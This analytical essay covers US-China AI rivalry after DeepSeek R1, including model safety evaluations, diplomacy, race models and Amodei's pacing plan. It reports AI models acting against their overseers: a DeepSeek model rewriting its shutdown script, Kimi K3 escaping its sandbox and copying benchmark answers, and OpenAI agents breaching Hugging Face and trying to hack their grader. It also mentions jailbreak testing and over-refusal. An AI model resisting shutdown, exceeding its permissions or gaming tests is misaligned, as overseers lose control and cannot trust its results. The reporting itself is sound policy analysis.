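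The policy addresses the main weakness of the early tests, because it covers the version of a model that people will download. Comparing a new model with those already available also makes sense, since a model no better at hacking than an existing open one adds little to what attackers can already do.

The lower tiers, however, have no fixed ceiling. Each time a company publishes a stronger open model, the limit for L1 rises, and a model that would once have needed the committee's approval no longer does. Moonshot's rule has the same problem. Maier reports that the company justified the release partly by pointing out that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. A rule like that gives defenders time to prepare, but it lets open models become as dangerous as the closed models of a few months earlier.

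The committee will have at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's management and staff, and will invite outside experts only when necessary. Liu doubts that companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit.

DeepSeek also had a recent reason to act. About a week earlier, the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI had reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down. The model did this in 40% of runs without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). People who download the weights get the model without those guardrails.

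### Comparisons with American models in 2026

The most detailed comparison is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026). GLM-5.2 did better than R1-0528 had in tests less than a year earlier. None of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on it. It also withstood automated attacks for longer than other open-weight models, though not for as long as closed American ones. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used jailbreaks. But it answered sensitive questions about biology much more often than the American models did, and it never refused on ten tasks that involved developing an attack step by step.

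The nonprofit SaferAI reached a harsher verdict in August. GLM-5.2 refused none of its hacking or biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI couldn't complete the hacking test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The wording of the requests probably explains part of the difference from CAISI's results, because GLM-5.2 tended to refuse plainly malicious requests and comply with those that looked like ordinary technical work. Kimi K3 had a similar weakness, as its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in tests by UK AISI and CAISI.

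Models can also cause problems by refusing too many requests. A breach of Hugging Face's systems involved OpenAI's models. Axios reported that the company used GLM-5.2 to investigate the breach after American models declined to help.

Concordia AI's monitoring suggests that a company's nationality is a poor guide to its safety record. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* reports that the GPT and Claude families had consistently low risk scores. Models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax became riskier and then improved on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical risks. Loss-of-control risk rose sharply in Grok, an American model family. Chinese companies also differed from each other, since Tencent's Hunyuan models became much riskier in biology.

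The improvement was mostly in safeguards against misuse. According to a May 2026 headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, these safeguards were improving across the industry while safety against loss of control was stagnating.

Companies' openness about safety does not differ neatly by country either. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme AI risks, graded nine companies. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not answer its survey, and neither did America's xAI or France's Mistral, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Protection against existential risks was the weakest category across the industry.

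### Misbehaviour by American models

A model that reliably refuses harmful requests may still misbehave when it works as an agent. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that in late July 2026, agents built on OpenAI and Anthropic models took unauthorised actions online during tests by Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute found 19 instances in 122 attempts, some directed at real people and organisations. The attacks failed, and the testers had switched off the models' safety filters, according to Willison (2026).

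In a comparable incident, Moonshot's K3 reached the open internet during a hacking test, downloaded the answers and copied the solution, according to The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026). Callahan (2026), in *Kimi K3 Escaped Its Sandbox and Cheated the Benchmark*, reports that the American security firm that ran the test blamed the model's lack of guardrails, while the UK institute blamed the firm's test setup. The testing conditions were too different to show whether Chinese or American agents misbehave more often.

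Some evaluators have an interest in the result. NIST's announcement contains a political message as well as technical findings, quoting the US commerce secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". But bias can't explain the whole difference in safeguards, because the Beijing Academy also found that DeepSeek's model was much easier to misuse than OpenAI's.

### Which expectation fits better

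Hawks were right that R1 offered weaker protection against misuse than the best American models, and this was still true of Chinese models in 2026. But cooperation advocates better predicted how Chinese developers' behavior would change. When Moonshot announced K3 in July 2026, the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Within five months, Z.ai had delayed a release, Moonshot had removed hacking data, and DeepSeek had set conditions for publishing weights. These precautions came as Chinese models grew much more capable of causing harm, which is when cooperation advocates had expected them.

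Hawks can reply that all of this happened while American companies were ahead. Moonshot could publish K3.1 Pro and still keep to its rule because stronger closed models already existed. A Chinese company in the lead would have to choose between holding back its best work and abandoning the rule, a choice no Chinese developer has yet faced.

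## The claim that calling it a race misleads

R1 prompted much talk of AI development as a race that either the US or China would win. Advocates of cooperation objected for three reasons. They expected a closer race to make both countries less careful. They thought freely available models gave the two countries a shared safety problem, which chip controls made harder to solve. And some argued that Chinese companies wanted cheap, widely used models more than a decisive lead. Later events partly support each claim, but in November 2026 the US tightened its chip rules and held a summit with China on AI in the same week.

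### Bengio's warning about a closer race

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of machine learning, led the first International AI Safety Report, which came out nine days after R1. He told the Guardian that day that R1 would probably mean a closer race, which was usually bad for safety. He said a developer that believes it is far ahead can be careful, while one that believes its rival is level has to speed up and may pay less attention to safety. A week later, *AI arms race 'risks amplifying the existential dangers of superintelligence'* (Clarke, 2025) reported his warning that it was dangerous to keep investing in computing power without oversight. In VinFuture Prize's *‘AI godfather’ sounds the alarm on growing risks in the AI race*, Bengio said everyone could suffer if the United States and China overlooked safety while trying to outpace each other.

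Hawks such as Amodei reason in nearly the same way as advocates of cooperation, so both camps could cite a fall in American safety standards after R1 as evidence for their view. They disagree mainly about the remedy, since hawks want a wider American lead over China and advocates of cooperation want an agreement.

### Whether evenly matched countries should race

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib made the most detailed case for an agreement in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025). They doubted that R1 had put China level with the US, because OpenAI had already announced o3, but they argued that if the two countries were level, both should race less.

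They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, with the opponent still at mile zero, should probably run. If both start level and can agree to call the race off, they should do that instead. Suppose winning is worth $W$, losing costs $L$, calling it off is worth nothing and a runner wins with probability $p$. The expected value of running is

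$$pW - (1-p)L$$

which is positive only if $p > L/(W+L)$. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, a runner needs a better than 75% chance. A country far ahead might have that, but two evenly matched countries don't.

This seems to contradict Bengio, who expected a closer race to make countries hurry. But he was predicting what they would do, while Goldstein and Salib were recommending what they should do. Both can be right, as a standard model of contests in economics illustrates. Each country chooses how much effort to spend, and its chance of winning is its share of the total effort, with American effort multiplied by an advantage $a$. If winning instead of losing is worth $V$ to each, and each responds as well as it can to the other, both spend

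$$\frac{aV}{(1+a)^2}$$

With $a = 9$, the US wins 90% of the time and each country spends 9% of $V$. With $a = 1$, each wins half the time and spends 25%. If "effort" includes skipping safety tests, evenly matched countries skip more of them, which is what Bengio feared. A truce is also worth more to evenly matched countries, because each would save 25% of $V$ instead of 9%.

In the model, even the narrowest lead wins everything. Goldstein and Salib also consider a race in which a lead becomes more valuable the larger it gets, as it might if AI speeds up economic and military growth. In that case a small lead is worth little, and the other side can easily match the effort that went into it. This won't reassure anyone who thinks the first country to build a particular system will win outright.

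Whether it makes sense to race also depends on whether a truce is available. Goldstein and Salib agree that without one, a runner who starts level should "run like mad". They proposed a joint laboratory with an American and a Chinese chief executive, in which the two countries would share control and profits equally. It would have to stay at the frontier, so that neither country had much to gain from a secret project. They cite New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the US and Russia, as evidence that rivals can check on each other, though they acknowledge that its checks broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine. They also expect the most powerful AI to need large, conspicuous industrial sites, but Kaplan's account of Anthropic's fairly small training runs makes that less certain.

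### What the US government and companies did in 2025

Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call", and CSET noted that the investor Marc Andreessen called R1 a "Sputnik moment". Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress used the same comparison in testimony to Congress, where he recommended measures on research, energy and talent to keep the US ahead. CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* advised the administration to take a long-term view rather than retaliate, and to invest in everyday uses of AI as well as the most advanced systems.

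Two weeks after Trump's remark, Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The US and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration, which China and dozens of other countries signed. Much of this would probably have happened without R1, though it looks like the reaction Bengio had feared. Trump had cancelled President Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January, the day DeepSeek released R1 and before anyone in Washington had reacted to it. National Law Review's *US AI Export Controls and Strategic Shifts Under Trump Administration* describes the cancellation as part of a shift from reducing risk to promoting innovation.

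The timing of OpenAI's releases is also ambiguous. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 47* describes o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model OpenAI released on 31 January, as the company's response to R1. But Altman had announced on 17 January, three days before R1's release, that o3-mini would be ready in a couple of weeks.

The case that OpenAI hurried is stronger for Deep Research, a tool that uses o3 to browse the web and write reports. Altman promised on 27 January to bring some releases forward, and OpenAI launched Deep Research a week later without publishing any information about safety tests. When a journalist asked, the company said it had tested the underlying model and checked whether browsing made it more dangerous, according to Transformer's *How to think about DeepSeek*. OpenAI published the full safety report about three weeks after the launch, so outsiders couldn't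 examine the results when the first customers began using the tool.

In March, OpenAI and Anthropic used R1 to argue for different policies when the White House asked for advice on its AI plan. OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek showed the American lead was narrowing, and asked for relief from state AI laws and for freedom to train on copyrighted material. Anthropic cited R1's answers about biological weapons and asked the government to test powerful American and foreign models for threats to national security.

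The White House adopted parts of both in July. Its plan, *Winning the Race*, opens by describing a race for "global dominance" in AI and proposes steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome rules. But it also calls for government testing of frontier models and for research on understanding and controlling AI systems. The plan led to CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek's models.

The Financial Times published the clearest report of reduced testing in April 2025, saying that OpenAI gave some safety testers days when they had once had months. People familiar with the company blamed competitive pressure. But OpenAI's closest competitors were American, so the pressure would have existed even if DeepSeek had never released R1.

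The events of 2025 mostly fit Bengio's prediction that developers would hurry and officials would show less interest in caution, although the government's interest in testing is some evidence against it. These events don't show how much of the hurry and the reduced interest in caution R1 caused.

### Triolo's argument for working with China

Paul Triolo, a consultant who writes the newsletter AI Stack Decrypted, was more concerned with people outside both governments. He argued that R1 had put a strong reasoning model within reach of criminals and terrorists in any country, who could use it against either the US or China. Neither government could withdraw it. He concluded that the two should work together more closely on AI safety, and that chip controls made this harder by damaging their relationship. He also doubted that the US could design controls precise enough to block dangerous uses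 without doing a great deal of other harm.

Someone can accept Triolo's view of the danger and still prefer restrictions on China to cooperation. Senator Josh Hawley also thought Chinese open models were dangerous, but he called for legislation that would have sent Americans to prison for using them, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek’s hidden security risks foreshadow AI’s future*. A US ban would not stop attackers in other countries, which favours Triolo's position, but cooperation helps only if both governments are willing to share information about attacks.

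Events in autumn 2025 fit his view of the controls. In late September the US extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of companies it had blacklisted. China answered in October with sweeping controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for electronics and weapons. Triolo blamed the American controls for provoking China and putting the relationship "back at the brink". Trump and Xi agreed on a truce at the end of October, and each side suspended its new measures.

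### The AI talks of 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026. A few days later, a Chinese spokesman announced that they had agreed to a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much the new channels would achieve, and Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) concluded that the strategic competition had not changed. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, pointed out that the leaders had signed nothing on AI.

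The dialogue took place in September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that it was part of the regular trade talks. It was the first AI dialogue under Trump, as Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) had expected, but Biden's officials had already discussed AI risks with Chinese officials in Geneva in May 2024.

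Trump's public position was very different from what his officials were proposing in private. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that Trump told the United Nations that the US rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later he wrote that he wanted to leave the matter "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Bessent had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Xi, standing next to Trump at the White House, said AI must always remain "under human control".

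At the end of Xi's visit, both governments published the results. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions, which are almost identical and differ mainly in their name for the technology. The White House said the two sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", but the Chinese text still uses "AI".

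Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, but Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough or what each side would tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthrough, though analysts thought the working groups might keep disputes from escalating. The governments had promised another exchange on AI for November. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that Bessent announced a new dialogue that month, but it is unclear whether this was the promised exchange.

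Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Much less of what they reportedly agreed there is in writing.

| Reported agreement | Who announced it | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue on AI (September) | both governments, in writing | first held in September, next exchange due in November |
| Channel for AI incidents (September) | both governments, in writing | no published rules on what counts as an incident |
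| "Minimum guardrails" for AI (November) | news reports of the Shenzhen meeting | no published content |
| Human involvement in major military operations (November) | Bessent, in a television interview | no published method for carrying it out |

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders discussed superintelligence without going into what it meant. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that at the same meeting, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi again called for human control.

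The next day, Bessent said the military understanding was that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks mentioned this. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how it would work. Biden and Xi had made a similar commitment in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new version seems to cover more kinds of operation, but "major" and "involved" are both vague.

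### Whether chip controls got in the way

The Shenzhen summit is a fairly good test of Triolo's argument. The Commerce Department filed its rule on remote access, the strictest chip rule in years, on the Monday of the summit week, and it took effect on Thursday, the day Trump met Xi. If chip controls made AI talks impossible, China would have cancelled the meeting or refused to discuss AI, and it did neither.

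Export controls and diplomacy had coexisted before. The US held its 2024 talks with China in Geneva after two rounds of chip controls, and it restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China about two weeks after Biden and Xi reached their understanding on nuclear weapons. Chinese commentators expected the US to tighten its controls before the September talks, according to Asia Times (2026), but their government still took part.

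But China had other reasons to come to Shenzhen. It was hosting the annual meeting of Pacific economies there, and its trade truce with the US was due to expire in January. The controls may also have hurt less than they once did, since Bessent said China was ordering few of the H200 chips it could still buy. A rule issued when China had less to gain from the meeting might have ended the talks, as the restrictions of September 2025 nearly did.

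The summit is therefore evidence against the strong version of Triolo's claim, that controls prevent cooperation, but not against a weaker version, that they keep it shallow. Xi made loosening the controls one of his main requests in September, according to Roytburg, but the US tightened them two months later. China might have offered more on safety in return for chips. Inspections or a joint laboratory would require far more trust than a hotline.

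Later events also give only modest support to Goldstein and Salib's argument. The two governments did start to cooperate, but they agreed to the dialogue in May, when CAISI put China's best model eight months behind and Moonshot had not yet released Kimi K3, so a sudden loss of the American lead can't explain the decision.

### Cheap models and wide use

Calling the contest a race could also mislead people about what Chinese companies want. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that they are "racing along other axes of progress", partly because of constraints on the industry and partly because of Beijing's priorities. The best-known of these axes are low prices and wide use. A June 2026 Brookings podcast, *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*, discussed why the two countries had chosen different strategies.

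Chinese open-weight models have spread widely. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that they accounted for about 17% of downloads from Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American models did. OpenRouter's own study found that Chinese open-weight models' share of use on its platform rose from about 1% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was the most-used model there in November 2026. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek was two to four times as popular in Africa as in other regions.

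These figures measure different things, and none covers all use of AI. A company can download a model thousands of times automatically, or download it once and serve millions of people. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who can easily switch to a cheaper model, so its figures probably exaggerate the Chinese share of the whole market. Still, all the figures suggest that Chinese models are used much more widely than before R1.

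Beijing's policy also fits this claim. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that since R1's release the government had increasingly treated AI as a source of economic growth and encouraged its use nationwide. In August 2025 China's cabinet set a target for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70% "penetration" by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Chinese state media also presented DeepSeek as an example of technology that serves the public. CGTN (2025) contrasted the January meeting between the Chinese premier and Liang with the attendance of American technology executives at Trump's inauguration, and wrote that progress like DeepSeek's must serve the people before corporate interests.

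China has extended this approach abroad. Three days after the White House published *Winning the Race*, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. China launched it in July 2026 with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. According to Roytburg, China presented the organisation to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of letting a few American companies dominate. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council that safety measures must not become a way to deny countries technology.

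But Chinese developers may still want the lead. Stanford FSI's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* reports that Liang's ultimate goal is artificial general intelligence, a system that can understand and learn tasks as a human can. According to the report, DeepSeek made its models cheap so that it could get further with the chips it had. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named a more ambitious long-term goal for his company, artificial superintelligence.

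A company that cannot carry out the largest training runs will tend to compete on price whether or not it wants to lead. Its use of additional chips would therefore be better evidence of its aims than its popularity. Liang's reported complaint to investors about compute and the size of Moonshot's K3 suggest that Chinese developers would use many of those chips to build stronger models. Cheap, widely used models are part of Chinese strategy, but that strategy is partly a result of export controls, so it might change if the controls ended.

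### The hawks' reply

Hawks reply that the contest exists whatever anyone calls it. A speaker quoted in Transformer argued in early 2025 that two longtime adversaries with very different systems would by default "race to build it as fast as they can". The speaker thought some progress was possible at the margin, and that really compelling evidence might change more.

The spread of Chinese models can also support this reply, because countries can compete over adoption too. Three days after R1's release, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Open-Source AI and the Future* (2025) described open-source AI as an important part of the competition. The National Interest's *Dynamic Precision Export Control* describes a contest over whose chips, software and tools will become the default in developing countries. The White House's 2025 plan encouraged American companies to release open models for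 much the same reason. Arena Magazine's *Welcome to the Everything Race* describes the US and China as competing for AI supremacy "and everything else". China's government set its own goal of leading in its 2017 AI plan, which aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

This is a good answer to anyone who denies that the two countries are competing, but most advocates of cooperation accept that they are. They object to the word "race" because it also assumes that there is a finish line, that only one country can win, and that the loser will have no second chance. Trade rivals compete for decades without any of these being true. Growth in chip sales, Chinese downloads or government rhetoric can't settle whether these assumptions hold for AI, because all three would also grow in an ordinary commercial rivalry. The main reason to think the assumptions might hold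 is Amodei's argument that a temporary lead could become permanent.

Calling the contest a race also seems to have affected diplomacy less than critics feared. Bessent said in the same interview that American companies had to keep their lead and that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". Amodei, who had argued after R1 that only the US and its allies should have the most powerful AI, asked the UN Security Council for shared rules in September 2026. According to Roytburg, he wanted to start with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would next develop ways to verify each other's commitments, and then set up a global alert system. Anthropic was still arguing for tighter chip controls that year.

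## The claim that R1 made slowing down impossible

If American companies slow down to make AI safer and Chinese companies carry on, developers beyond the reach of American law may end up with the most powerful AI. Some commentators concluded from R1 that the US could no longer be careful without falling behind. In September 2026 Amodei, the best-known hawk to write about R1, called for the American industry to slow down. Nobody has tried slowing down yet, so the claim is untested. Rough estimates suggest that the US could delay by several months without losing its lead. The extra year or two that Amodei hoped for would probably require a bigger lead or slower Chinese progress.

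### Smith's argument in January 2025

The economics writer Noah Smith made the case on his blog, Noahpinion, soon after R1's release. He had two American measures in mind. President Biden's executive order made developers of advanced models run safety tests and report the results, and a California bill would have made them liable if their AI caused a major disaster. Trump had cancelled the order and California's governor had vetoed the bill, but Smith thought R1 showed that both had been doomed from the start:

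1. Reporting and liability rules add to developers' costs and so slow them down.
2. The US government "can only slow down American models".
3. Chinese companies can now build frontier models, and China is unlikely to copy American rules.
4. American safety laws would therefore hand China the lead.

Smith still favored safety work that would not hold American companies back. He suggested that the government pay for monitoring and for research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want). He also supported the chip controls.

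His conclusion depends on how long a rule would delay a company and how far ahead that company is, and he estimated neither. A reporting rule might delay a company by a few days, which matters little if the company is months ahead. He was also too pessimistic about Chinese companies, since by December 2026 Z.ai had delayed a release and Moonshot had removed hacking data from a model's training.

Amodei accepted much of the argument. In his February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he called the claim that China would jump ahead if the US slowed down "absolutely correct". He therefore wanted export controls to create a lead, part of which the US could use to work on safety. He doubted that the two countries would agree to a pause without compelling evidence of a danger to both, and told people who wanted a pause that their "number one task" was to develop that evidence.

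### Amodei's plan for pacing

On 12 September 2026 Amodei decided that the evidence was strong enough for the American industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. One is that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other is the breach of Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents, which attacked systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded them. They did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

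He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about these dangers from them. In 2026 an extra year or two could, in his view, greatly reduce the risk. He does not want to halt training, and proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the access an employee would have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
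2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. The US and its allies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Under the plan, American companies would slow down only as much as their lead over China allows, because otherwise Chinese projects "will pull ahead". Shultz (2026) quotes this passage in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* and objects that Amodei offers no evidence that people in China are unconcerned about losing control of AI.

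Amodei also wanted the American lead to grow. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington to withhold advanced chips and chipmaking machines from China and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. He also asked for measures on distillation and on security at AI companies. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (People's Daily, 2026) quotes his forecast that these measures would widen the lead "significantly over the next 3-5 years". The controls would therefore gain the time that the slowdown would use up, as in his 2025 interview.

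According to Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the former head of Google DeepMind, quickly agreed with him. Trump did not, and wrote that "whoever wins AI, wins". Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, point out that the companies had not yet agreed on what counts as a proper pace. They could define it, for example, by what models can do or by how much compute goes into research. They would then need a way to check compliance and a government willing to stop any company from breaking the agreement.

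In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing itself. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic was already running a 14-day version of the speed limit internally. Amodei still considered stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first and partly because he believes companies can build it safely. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) complains that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it.

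### What six months at half speed would cost

Suppose the US has a seven-month lead, roughly the average from 2023 to 2025, and both countries normally progress at the same speed. If American companies work at half speed for six months while Chinese companies carry on as before, the US makes three months' worth of normal progress and China makes six, so the lead falls from seven months to four.

But Chinese companies might slow down too. They learn from American models and papers, and if the frontier moves more slowly, they have less to learn from. Moonshot also justifies publishing its weights partly by pointing to stronger closed models that are already available, so slower American releases could delay Moonshot's releases too.

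Let $s$ be American speed as a fraction of normal, $T$ the number of months the slowdown lasts, and $f$ the share of Chinese progress that rises and falls with the speed of the frontier. China's speed is then $1 - f(1-s)$, and

$$\text{lead lost} = T(1-s)(1-f)$$

The first part, $T(1-s)$, is the delay in American companies reaching a given level of ability. Six months at half speed is a three-month delay. If the lead must not fall below zero, the longest possible delay is the lead divided by $1-f$.

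| Share of Chinese progress that follows the frontier's speed | Lead after six months at half speed | Longest delay with a seven-month lead | Longest delay with a three-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 months | 7 months | 3 months |
| 50% | 5.5 months | 14 months | 6 months |
| 75% | 6.25 months | 28 months | 12 months |
| 100% | 7 months | no limit | no limit |

A one-year delay, the least Amodei hoped for, would therefore use up a seven-month lead unless at least 42% of Chinese progress follows the frontier. With the three-month lag that Raschka measured in December 2026, the share would have to be at least 75%. China could also speed up in response. If it worked 10% faster during the six months, the US would lose 3.6 months of its lead instead of three.

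### Forethought's case that the US can afford it

Parrack, writing for the research organisation Forethought in October 2026, thinks this kind of calculation is based on the wrong lead. He argues that a few months' advantage in research is worth little while China can copy American models or steal their weights, and that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much compute. Slowing down research does not use up chips, and it gives American companies time to improve their security, which he thinks is not on course to withstand a hostile government.

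In his version of pacing, companies might cap the compute they use for research but would keep serving users. He has three main reasons for thinking the US has enough leeway to do this.

Rushing also causes setbacks. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and the company had notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. A steadier pace that prevented such setbacks might plausibly not slow the US down at all, but only if the slowdown was about as long as the setbacks it prevented.

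More compute also makes research faster, though not in proportion. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. This is close to a square-root rule:

$$\sqrt{3.5} \approx 1.9$$

By that rule, an American lab could match its Chinese rival's research speed with 29% of its own compute. With 57%, twice the rival's total, it could do research about 1.4 times as fast as the rival. If the American lab slowed to half speed, it would work at 0.95 times the Chinese lab's speed, so China would barely gain.

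Finally, the US could run far more AI in its economy and its armed forces. If China has one unit of compute and the US has nine, and each puts half a unit into research, the US has 8.5 units left and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. This treats American research as a single project. If four American labs each spent half a unit, the ratio would still be 14 to 1.

If American labs really do research almost twice as fast, however, their lead should have been growing, but CAISI's estimates show it roughly flat up to spring 2026. One explanation is that Chinese labs make up the difference by learning from the frontier. Their own research would then account for about $1/1.9$, or 53%, of their progress, and learning from the frontier for the other 47%. At that share, a seven-month lead would allow a delay of about 13 months, and a three-month lead just under six.

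I would treat 47% as a high estimate. Papers and models that are already public would remain useful after the frontier slowed down, so Chinese companies would not immediately lose all the benefits of following. The speed advantage may also be too recent to have affected the lag, because AI has only lately become very useful for AI research.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a tenfold compute advantage is worth one to two years. The efficiency gains discussed earlier imply a similar lead. If the compute needed for a given ability falls fourfold a year, a country with a tenth of the compute can reach that ability about 1.7 years later. If it falls sixfold a year, the delay is about 1.3 years. Either lead would be long enough for Amodei's extra year. But Chinese models were only months behind in 2026, so evidently much of the US advantage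 in chips was not producing a lead in models.

### Three ways the compute advantage could fail

Parrack considers three objections, each of which would be a serious problem if it proved right.

China might pool its compute while American companies keep theirs separate. Parrack writes that each American frontier lab could match half of China's compute with a small fraction of its own. This was not true of xAI at the end of 2025, when it had about 660,000 H100-equivalents and half of China's total was roughly 930,000. American labs have grown since, but a Chinese project with pooled compute could still be a much stronger competitor than any Chinese company is now.

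Export controls might also fail while the US is going slowly, and the scale of chip smuggling up to 2026 makes that risk hard to dismiss. If an American lab's advantage in compute over a Chinese rival fell from 3.5 times to 2 times, its research would be only 1.4 times as fast by the square-root rule. At half speed, the lab would then move at about 0.7 times its rival's speed, and its lead would shrink quickly.

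The remaining worry is that the US might lose its lead by accident. This is more likely because the usual measure of the lag would not show the loss at first. In the example where China's speed doesn't change, China ends the six-month slowdown at a level that American companies reached one month before it began. The backward-looking lag is therefore still seven months, though China now needs only four months to reach the American level. If the US then returned to full speed, the measured lag would start to fall a month later and reach four months only four months after the slowdown ended. A government relying on this measure could keep slowing down long after it should have stopped, so it would also need to compare the two countries' current abilities directly.

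### "A gift to China"

Other critics think the plan would help China even if the arithmetic is right. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, describes two ways to win in AI: publish the open-weight model everyone else builds on, or reach superintelligence first. He argues that pacing threatens both. The plan relies on an owner being able to withdraw a faulty model, which is impossible with open weights, so he expects it to stifle American open models. Leavy says that China already leads in open models and that users downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months.

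The three steps don't ban open weights, but safety standards strict enough for Amodei's purposes could well delay their release. Most open models are behind the frontier, though, so a limit on only the most capable systems might not affect them. Leavy's objection about superintelligence is weaker the more China's progress depends on the frontier.

Hal Brands wants to remove that uncertainty. In *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (AEI, 2026), he says a country that wants to pace the frontier also needs to get serious about ensuring Chinese restraint. A reciprocal slowdown would put the US in the last row of the table, where a delay of any length doesn't reduce its lead. But each government would need to check that the other was complying. In *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (2026), josefely argues that a one-sided slowdown doesn't work and surveys ways to verify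 a joint one. Singer cautions that the science of verification is still young and that nobody is sure what is technically possible.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that the proposal came from Anthropic, which was ahead of OpenAI and preparing to go public. A company in that position gains if everyone slows down and keeps their place. This is a good reason not to let the industry write its own rules, but it doesn't show that the plan is insincere, because Altman and Musk supported it too, even though a slowdown would make it harder for their companies to overtake Anthropic.

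### China's reply

China's Foreign Ministry rejected the essay two days after it appeared. A spokesman said "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to an Associated Press report on ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

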